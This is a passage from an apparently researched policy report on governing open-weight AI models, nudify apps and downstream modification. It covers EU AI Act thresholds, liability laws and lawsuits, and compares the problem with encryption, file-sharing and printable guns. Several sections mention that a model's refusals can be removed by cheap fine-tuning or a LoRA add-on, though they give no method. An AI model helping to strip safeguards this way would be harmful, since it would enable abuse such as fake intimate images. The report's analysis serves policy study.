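The weights remained available from model hubs throughout, so the removals could do little to keep Europeans and Koreans from using the model. But the regulators' complaint was about data, and someone who runs R1 on a private computer sends no prompts to DeepSeek. The complaint therefore didn't apply to users who switched to running the model locally, though it still applied to those who switched to DeepSeek's website, because their prompts still went to the company. In South Korea, the suspension gave DeepSeek a reason to change its practices, because it wanted to return to the stores.

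### Models that run on the phone

Some apps need no server once the user has the weights. PocketPal AI, for example, lets people download open-weight language models small enough for a phone and chat with them offline. App store reviewers can examine the app, but the user may later load a model that didn't exist at the time.

Apple has long forbidden apps to download code that changes their functions. Model weights are data rather than ordinary code, but replacing them can change what an app does just as much. Apple also holds developers responsible for some kinds of outside software their apps offer, such as chatbots. It could extend that responsibility to every model an app offers for download, but models users bring from elsewhere would be harder to cover.

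Apple and Google could admit only apps that limit users to a fixed list of tested models. This would keep notorious models out, but it would also exclude researchers' own models and delay new ones. The stores could also require apps to check each image before displaying it. Apple already offers developers a tool that detects nudity without sending the picture off the phone, though it works only if the user or a parent has turned it on. Text would be much harder to check.

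A check built into the operating system would also cover apps installed from outside the store, but it would mean inspecting what people do privately on their phones. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to scan photographs for known child abuse images as users uploaded them to its cloud, but abandoned it after privacy advocates objected.

Removal is also weaker against these apps, because no court can disable the installed copies by shutting down a server.

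### Back as a website

An app that relies on a server can easily return as a website, because the developer still has the model, the server and perhaps the customers' email addresses. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "for everything else there is always the open Internet." In the network that AI Forensics found, the hidden menu was already a web page that loaded inside the app. The network's operators were at one point registering about 30 new app websites a week.

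The developer loses the store's search results and one-tap payments, and has to find a payment company. Some customers may trust an unknown website less. But nudify sites can attract large audiences without the stores. The Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sites San Francisco sued had more than 200 million visits in six months.

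No study has followed an app's users after its removal, so it is unknown how many switch to other tools. Switching is probably least common among people who came across the feature in an ordinary photo editor, since they may never have gone looking for a nudify site. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in TVNET's *Из AppStore удалили приложения для "раздевания" после расследования Би-би-си*, wants to make such tools much harder to reach. App stores can do that for millions of casual users at once, but a determined user can still reach the tools through a browser.

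### Two companies and a billion phones

Apple says in its guidelines that it will reject content "over the line", and it defines the line with a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". A developer who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to Apple, but in most countries the App Store is the only way to offer an iPhone app to the general public.

Governments have used this dependence to get apps removed. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting guide made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. In October 2025 Apple complied with a US Justice Department request to remove ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents. ICEBlock existed only for the iPhone, so new users in the United States had no practical way to install it.

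Russians with Android phones could still install Navalny's app from outside Google Play. People can also install nudify apps this way after Google removes them. Google's identity checks may deter some makers of abusive apps, but having to give Google a legal name may also deter dissidents from publishing.

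## Who is legally responsible for a model that someone else made?

A developer rejected by an app store or model hub can go elsewhere, whereas a law applies throughout a country. But the law has to hold someone responsible for the harm, and with an altered open-weight model, that could be any of several parties. For example, one company might publish the weights, someone else modify the model so that it no longer refuses requests, another company build an app on the result, and a customer use it.

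### Provider or deployer?

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI for private purposes don't count as deployers, so a pupil who makes a fake nude at home falls under criminal law instead.

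The heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Deployers of these systems have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

A business that builds on someone else's AI system can still take on the heavier duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text from July 2026, this happens if the business puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An example of the last is a recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's original maker is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must share documentation, disclose known weaknesses and allow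 tests, unless it clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

These rules have had little effect so far. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting its guidance on substantial modification and on who is responsible for what.

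### One third of the original computation

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies such a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is

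computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original.

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. The threshold is therefore 10^24 operations, and a modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to cross it.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the threshold. Gomes cites AISI's finding that it can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Training on fifty examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, would take about 10^17 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold.

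A modifier who can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute has to use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the lower substitute would reduce the threshold thirtyfold, but the modification would still be more than 300,000 times too small to reach it.

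Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the modifications that matter most for safety fall below the threshold. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the test, which it described as mainly forward-looking. The one-third figure is also only an indicator. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the degree of change required is decided case by case, so the Commission could in principle argue that a tiny change significantly raised a model's systemic risk.

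However, a much lower threshold for treating modifiers as providers would not help a great deal. A modifier who becomes a provider must document the modification, but has to assess the danger only if the original model had systemic risk. Documentation duties would hardly deter someone who publishes an uncensored model anonymously, and a low threshold could impose them on thousands of harmless hobbyists and small firms.

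The Commission justifies the one-third rule by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will alter the systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. But this applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 training operations, and the model in the example took less than a third of that.

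Companies that build ordinary products gain most from the rule. A company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that such a minor modification complies with the Act. The model's documentation may then describe a version that nobody is using.

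The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to use the enforcement powers it has had since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when cooperation fails. An anonymous uploader is unlikely to join these discussions.

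### What open-source publishers don't have to do

The developer who uploads a model to a hub is its provider, not the hub. The Act waives three duties for a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

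Models with systemic risk get no exemption, and neither do models that the developer makes money from, for example by charging commercial users for a separate licence. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that collecting users' personal data in return for access usually counts as making money.

The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free, so a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model may have no duties under it, however much computation the model took.

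### A European ban based on what a system makes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has no computation threshold and no exemption for small firms. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and according to Mayer Brown (2026), providers had until 2 December to comply.

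A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for making such material, as a nudify app is. The provider of a system with other purposes, such as a general image editor, breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the banned material with the system "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make this material, so a business that gets such a picture by accident is not liable.

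In the recitals, the European Union gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. The recitals also allow the response to reported misuse to depend on how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. The release method matters because a publisher can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.

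The law does not define "significant technical modification", which makes the phrase difficult for open-weight publishers. Suppose a publisher releases an image model that refuses to undress people, and someone gets round the refusal with a LoRA add-on trained in minutes. If the LoRA is a significant modification, the publisher is not responsible for the result. If it isn't, the publisher needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and Gomes cites AISI's conclusion that current techniques for making them are insufficient. To side with the publisher, a court would have to call the LoRA significant under this law, although it is millions of times too small to count under the one-third rule.

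The ban covers exposed intimate parts, but not realistic pictures of someone in a bikini. The apps that switched from nudes to bikinis after complaints to Apple and Google therefore appear lawful under this rule, though other laws may apply.

National authorities can remove a banned product from the EU market, and the ban covers foreign developers who offer their products to people in Europe (Euronews, 2026). The ban doesn't directly oblige a web host or payment company to stop serving such a developer.

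### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. If a company builds a medical app on a free model and the app recommends a dangerous dose, an injured patient can sue the company without finding out who trained the model.

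Under the directive, a clinic that merely uses the app is normally not its manufacturer, so Gomes's claim that deployers of modified models bear product liability is too broad. A patient could still sue the clinic for negligence under national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a product it sells is not exempt.

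The directive suits accidents better than crimes. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. A pensioner who loses savings to an AI-written scam therefore has no claim under it. The victim of a fake nude would have to show psychological harm, and also that the app was defective even though it did what its maker intended.

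### American and British rules for small actors

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. But a nudify site that shows an image only to the customer who ordered it has arguably not published it, and so has not committed the offence.

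California's AB 621 lets victims sue those who run nudify services and those who knowingly help them, with damages of up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The law presumes that a company is liable if it supplies something such a service needs to operate and has not stopped 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. When state attorneys general wrote to payment companies in August 2025, they could only ask for help. AB 621, which California's governor signed that October, backs the same request with the threat of liability in California. Some companies may argue that the law is overridden by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what others post. How far this argument would succeed is unsettled.

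AB 316, another Californian law, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer, for example, cannot use that defence. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was to blame.

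Britain has made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government's Crime and Policing Bill added offences for the tools themselves. One makes it illegal to possess, make or supply AI tools optimised for child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The government later said it would use the same bill to ban making or supplying nudify tools. The possession offence reaches further than most of the rules above, because it can apply to someone who has a tool on a home computer and has never used it to produce a picture for anyone else.

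The last two laws in the table cover only the largest developers.

| Law | Whom it reaches | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI for intimate images and child abuse material | Providers of any size, and deployers who use a system for this | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Commercial makers and substantial modifiers of defective products | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
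| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that host them | Offence since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| California AB 621 | Nudify services and companies that knowingly help them | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | People who create or request fake intimate images of adults | Offences in force since February 2026 |
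| UK Crime and Policing Bill | People who make or supply the tools | Before Parliament in early 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties. These laws may improve the safety of a frontier model before its release, but someone who later removes its refusals uses far fewer than 10^26 operations and has no duties under either law.

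### When does liability deter?

In economic terms, the threat of a lawsuit changes what a business does if the expected cost of the harmful conduct exceeds the profit from it:

expected cost = chance of being held liable × the smaller of the damages and the assets a court can reach.

Suppose a nudify operator earns $1 million a year and hides behind a foreign shell company. Victims have a 2% chance of winning a case, and the court could reach $200,000 of the operator's assets. The operator's expected cost is $4,000, a minor business expense. Raising the damages from $250,000 to $10 million would not increase this cost, because the court could still reach only $200,000.

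The payment company that serves this operator, by contrast, has an address, a licence and plenty of money. It may earn $10,000 a year in fees from the site. If it has received evidence under AB 621 and has a 50% chance of owing $250,000, its expected cost is $125,000. It would therefore drop the site, even though it is much less to blame than the operator.

A defendant must also be able to foresee the harm, because nobody takes precautions against a danger they don't know about. This makes the knowledge requirement in AB 621 useful. If payment companies were liable for every hidden nudify site, and one adult merchant in a hundred secretly ran one, each adult merchant would carry an average risk of $2,500 (1% of $250,000). A company would do better to drop any merchant that earned it less than that, even though nearly all of them are lawful. When liability begins only after someone supplies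 evidence, the company can keep its other customers without taking that risk, but somebody else has to find the sites.

The EU's fines illustrate the problem of small defendants. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* puts the maximum fine for violating the ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. A nudify site with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which may be less than a month's revenue. An order to leave the market would hurt the site more, if a host or network operator enforced it.

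Most individual users have little money, so governments threaten them with prison instead. The threat can deter a pupil or an angry former partner, whom the victim can often identify. It does little to deter a foreign fraudster, and nothing to deter a state hacking group whose own government protects it.

### Lawsuits and fines so far

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under California's law against unfair business practices. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californian users. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business.

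Indicator estimated in 2025 that 18 nudify sites had together earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. Briver's $100,000 penalty equals between two and a half weeks' and four months' revenue for an average site in that group, though Briver's own earnings may have been quite different. The court-backed promise to stop probably mattered more than the penalty, but it binds only Briver. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and some Californians can disguise their location.

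In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the maker of CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025, and estimated that about 90% of the site's traffic came from them. If that estimate is right, Meta could hurt the business more by rejecting its advertisements than by winning damages. Meta had already been removing the advertisements, but Joy Timeline kept opening new accounts. The lawsuit let Meta appear as a victim of conduct it had profited from, since it had been paid for the advertisements.

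Individual victims have a harder time. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, which a classmate had allegedly used to make a fake nude of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that its operators live in Belarus. Even if she wins outright, she might get no money. By contrast, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, and xAI can be found and can certainly pay.

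Regulators elsewhere have won penalties against smaller targets. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 because its nudify site didn't check visitors' ages. An Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of several women, which is a large penalty for an individual and may well frighten people who post under their own names. None of these cases shows how much abuse stopped, because nobody tracked the defendants' customers.

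### Should the publisher of the weights pay?

The defendants in these cases ran a service or made a picture. Whether the developer of the underlying model should share the blame is much more disputed.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from altered copies. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have taken over that responsibility only if they spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The EU's one-third rule also exempts people who modify a model with relatively little compute, but it does not make the original developer liable for what they do.

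Supporters of holding publishers liable argue that the publisher is the last party that can act before control of the model is lost. It can filter the training data, test how easily people can remove the model's refusals, and postpone the release. It's also easy to find and often rich, unlike the stranger who alters the model. In their view, a company that releases a dangerous model without those precautions leaves the public to bear the harm.

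Opponents reply that a publisher can't supervise millions of copies, and that courts don't usually hold toolmakers responsible for customers' crimes. They also point out that publishers get little of the benefit. Suppose a free model is worth $100 million to its users, earns its publisher $1 million, and leads to $10 million of harm. Society gains $90 million, but a publisher who had to pay for all the harm would never release the model. A closed developer facing the same claim could at least raise its prices. This argument weakens as the possible harm grows, and no publisher could pay for a pandemic. For the worst dangers, a duty to test before release therefore makes more sense than a duty to compensate victims.

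In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) study developers who fine-tune or otherwise modify existing models. These developers can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards, which undermines rules on the original maker. But they are numerous and varied, so direct regulation would be hard to enforce and could hold back useful work. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and they suggest clarifying how ordinary negligence law applies to modifiers. According to Ansari, they would put duties on original developers and voluntary guidance before direct regulation of downstream developers.

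This order suits closed models better than open ones, because a publisher of weights can reduce the risk only before release, with techniques that often fail. A fair compromise would hold publishers responsible for what their models do as released or after trivial changes, and hold modifiers and sellers responsible for the rest. The EU's ban on nudify systems comes close to this, depending on how courts interpret "significant technical modification".

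Any such rule would bind some publishers much more than others. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where a European or American victim would struggle to enforce a judgment. The EU requires foreign publishers to keep a representative in Europe, but it exempts those whose models are open-source and don't pose systemic risk.

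## What happened when states tried to stop the spread of encryption, file-sharing and printable guns?

Governments were struggling to control the spread of files across borders long before anyone published model weights. In the 1990s, American officials tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country. Courts and film studios began acting against file-sharing in 2000, and gun regulators have tried to restrict designs for printable firearms since 2013.

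### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States treated it as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence.

The rules worked mainly through software companies, which wanted to sell worldwide. For most of the 1990s they could easily get permission only for short keys, typically 40 bits. The number of possible keys is

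keys = 2^(length in bits),

so a 40-bit key is one of about a trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. A 128-bit key has 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

The rules worked less well against people who gave software away. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad. US Customs investigated him for three years. In a declaration published by EFF, a digital rights group, he says officers detained him at an airport in November 1994 and questioned him without a lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that he had always denied putting the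 program on the internet himself. In *Re*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, McCullagh (1996) quotes the prosecutor's warning against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export".

By then, PGP was the worldwide standard for encrypting email, Zimmermann told Congress (*Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, 1996). But few people encrypted their email. When the researchers Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, only a third managed it. The export rules failed to contain PGP, but for years they still determined how well an ordinary foreign customer's browser protected a credit card number.

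The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written. An appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). The majority held that source code, the text that programmers write, is a form of expression, and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national interest, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and courts could not review refusals.

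The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program translates it into object code. The judges did not say whether object code is speech too.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The court dismissed the case in April 2000, and Bernstein lost a final challenge in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

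Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export strong encryption to most customers after a single review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. American companies were losing sales because foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

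The weak versions caused trouble long afterwards because many web servers continued to accept export-grade keys so that old browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers described an attack called Logjam, which tricked a modern browser and one of these servers into using a weak key that the attacker could break. About 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Some of them were American, so the export rule had weakened security in the United States as well as for the foreigners it was aimed at.

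### File-sharing

Napster, launched in 1999, let users copy music from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's servers, but those servers held the index people used to find them. Record companies sued, and a court ordered Napster to keep infringing songs out of the index. It could not, and it closed in July 2001. Users moved to programs such as Grokster that had no central index. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that Grokster could be liable for encouraging infringement, and the company soon shut down. By then many people were using BitTorrent, which no single company ran.

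Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster's launch. Most economists who have studied file-sharing find that it reduced sales, though it was not the only cause of the decline.

The closure of Megaupload, a file-storage site, gave researchers a good natural experiment. Prosecutors said 90% of its users had never uploaded anything. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department seized its servers, which held 25 million gigabytes of data. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. In December 2011 nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, but fewer than 2% of Americans had. If the closure sent people to legal shops, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States.

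Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5% over 18 weeks. Digital purchases rose by a further 2.5 to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited the sites. The same comparison a year later, when nobody had closed a major site, showed no such pattern.

The gain was small compared with Megaupload's audience. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December 2011 (counting people twice if they used both), while the closure produced roughly 53,500 to 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week, or about one a week for every 400 visitors. But the data cover only three studios' digital films, so they would not include other things former users may have bought.

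Tom's Hardware's *Research* describes a less favourable study of 1,344 films in 49 countries. Box-office revenue fell overall after the closure, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and rose only for films shown on more than 500 screens. Pirates may have advertised smaller films by recommending them to their friends.

Britain tried something milder. Courts ordered six internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block their customers from reaching pirate sites, while the sites themselves stayed up. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking. They used records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing, and compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users:

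change in visits to legal sites = general trend + effect of the block × earlier visits to the blocked sites.

A general rise in the popularity of streaming should affect all these groups, whereas the block should mostly affect the heavy users.

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Fell 80–95% | More visits to other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
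| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell 80–90% | Fewer visits to sites that store files, no fall for BitTorrent sites | Rose 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell 88% | Fewer visits | Rose 7–12% |

Some users also got round the first two blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country.

Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites made the difference. A user who loses one site probably knows another, but a user who loses 19 has to search for a new one, learn how it works and risk a virus, which makes a paid service more attractive. The later blocks probably didn't work by frightening people, because fear should have reduced visits to all kinds of pirate site, and in 2013 only the file-storing sites lost visitors.

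Legal streaming may also help explain the difference. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the first block, and few people then subscribed to any streaming service. By late 2013, blocked users had a better legal alternative. The study can't fully separate this effect from that of blocking more sites, and both probably mattered.

The effects were also modest. The 2014 round of blocks led an estimated 1.1 to 1.5% of affected people who had no paid service to sign up for one. The 122 heaviest users in the sample visited pirate sites much less afterwards, but still averaged nearly 80 visits a month.

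The study followed users for only three months after each round. The American film industry's trade association helps to fund the research programme behind it, though Danaher and colleagues say they worked without outside control. An earlier estimate for the 19-site block, in Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy*, was 12% rather than 8%. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes later research in which visits to paid streaming also rose, by 5.2%, when Brazil blocked 174 sites in 2021, although visits to other pirate sites increased too.

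Legal streaming seems to have done more for the music industry than any court order. Worldwide revenue from recorded music roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, mostly because of paid streaming. Piracy can also grow when legal access becomes less convenient. MUSO, a company that sells data on piracy, counted 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, up from 130 billion in 2020, as films and series spread across more subscriptions.

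### Printable guns

In December 2012 the printer company MakerBot removed designs for gun parts from its file-sharing website. Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, responded by launching its own website. In May 2013 the group published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic.

People downloaded Defense Distributed's printable gun files more than 100,000 times in two days. Most got them from Mega, a storage service that Megaupload's founder had opened after US authorities shut Megaupload down. The State Department then demanded that Defense Distributed remove the files, under the same arms export rules it had applied to the encryption program Snuffle. The group complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay.

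Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, because it gave more weight to the possible harm to national security. It did not decide the speech question. In June 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued to stop the settlement, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication. Wilson then sold the files by mail to American customers, which the export rules did not prevent.

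The Commerce Department later took over the controls. Since 2021 its rules have required a licence to post gun files online in a form that a printer can use directly. New Jersey had already gone further in 2018, making it a crime to give such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun makers. Delaware passed a similar law in 2021.

Legislators have since tried to regulate the printers themselves. Bills introduced in New York, Washington and California in 2026 would require 3D printers to detect and block gun parts. This resembles Gomes's proposal to control AI through chips instead of files, and it has the same weakness, because millions of existing printers have no such check. The check would also have to rely on shape alone, and a gun part can look much like a part of something else.

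No study of printed guns matches the ones on piracy. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, collected figures from police in 20 American cities, who recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024. Part of the increase may reflect officers getting better at recognising them. In 2023 police nationwide recovered about 27,500 privately made guns of all kinds, many of them assembled from kits. The two sets of figures cover different places and years, but they suggest that printed guns are a small but fast-growing part of the problem.

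The design files spread almost immediately, but printed guns took years to appear in significant numbers. In 2013 a suitable printer cost thousands of dollars, and the Liberator was a single-shot gun that was hard to make well. Printers have since become much cheaper, and hobbyists have published far better designs. Americans who want a gun can usually buy one anyway. In countries with strict gun laws, a printed gun is more useful to a criminal, but ammunition is also harder to get, which gives the authorities a second place to intervene.

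### What made the difference

| | Encryption | File-sharing | Printable guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the file enough by itself? | Yes, on any computer | Yes | No, it also took a printer, some skill and ammunition |
| Was there a legal substitute? | Foreign products | Paid streaming, once it existed | Factory-made guns, for people allowed to own them |
| Were most users casual? | Yes, most used whatever came with their browser | Yes | Most downloaders probably were, but not those who made guns |
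| Did American courts treat code as speech? | Yes for source code, in an opinion later withdrawn | Yes, but a court still banned a program that unlocked DVDs | Largely unsettled |

None of these governments managed to erase a file. They had more success where the file was of little use without something else, or where casual users could easily switch to a lawful product. They had the least success when they acted against one supplier and users already knew of others. The payment campaign against spam sellers fits this pattern, since it targeted a service that few other banks would provide.

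Free-speech law mattered less than people tend to think. The encryption ruling lost its legal force within months, and gun files spread even while Defense Distributed was losing in court. But the risk of losing in court may have led the government to loosen the encryption rules sooner.

### Do model weights behave like any of these?

Model weights are as easy to copy as the other files. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, about as much as 4,000 songs. A home connection of 100 megabits a second can download it in 21 minutes. Even Mistral Large 4, at about 500 GB, would take only 11 hours. Size did not stop Meta's LLaMA from leaking onto BitTorrent.

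Hardware limits the use of AI models more than the use of music files. Any phone can play a song, but a large model runs slowly or not at all on a cheap computer. In this respect model weights are closer to gun files, which also require a suitable machine. But many people already own a computer that can run a small model.

Model weights also go out of date, unlike copied films. A model from 2024 is well behind the best of 2026, so if developers stopped publishing new weights, the copies in circulation would slowly become less attractive for difficult work such as breaking into a well-defended network. Encryption controls could not benefit from this kind of aging, because strong encryption from 2000 is still strong. But a model that makes convincing fake nudes today will still make them in ten years, and the existence of newer models will not reduce the harm to victims.

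The file-sharing evidence is most relevant to casual users of nudify tools. It suggests that removing one site or app will mostly send them to another, while removing many at once would make some give up. But Danaher and colleagues measured success by the growth of legal streaming, and nobody can offer a legal way to make fake nudes of a classmate, so blocked users would have to find another illegal tool or stop. The number of users could fall by more than in the piracy studies, because many may have had only a passing interest, or by less, because no legal alternative draws them away.

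Other uses do have a lawful substitute. A novelist who wants a model without refusals might accept a commercial one that permits adult fiction, and a security researcher might apply for a vetted account. Gomes likewise expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where audits are possible, although he argues for open weights with controls built into the hardware. The streaming figures support that expectation, though they concern films rather than AI.

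American courts probably would not protect weights as they briefly protected Snuffle. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and another cryptographer could learn from reading it. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model would fill more than ten million pages that nobody could understand. Weights look more like object code, on which Fletcher and colleagues gave no opinion. A developer could still argue that publishing weights communicates a scientific result, since other researchers study and build on them.

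A government could license the release of model weights and avoid many of the faults the judges found by setting clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. The judges also noted that the presumption against such restraints may not hold where publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, though that would be hard to prove for a typical new model.

### The case against the comparison

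Readers have good reasons to distrust all three comparisons. People who cite encryption usually mean that control is futile, but they also know that strong encryption now protects banking, medical records and private messages, and that most experts think the export rules were a mistake. The history of encryption therefore suggests both that control failed and that it should have failed. If an uncensored model helped someone cause an epidemic, that would suggest only that control had failed.

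A partial reduction that counts as a success in the piracy studies would not be enough for some AI risks. A film studio benefits if 10% of pirates start paying. But if a hundred people wanted a model's help with a biological weapon and ten of them gave up, the other ninety would still be a threat.

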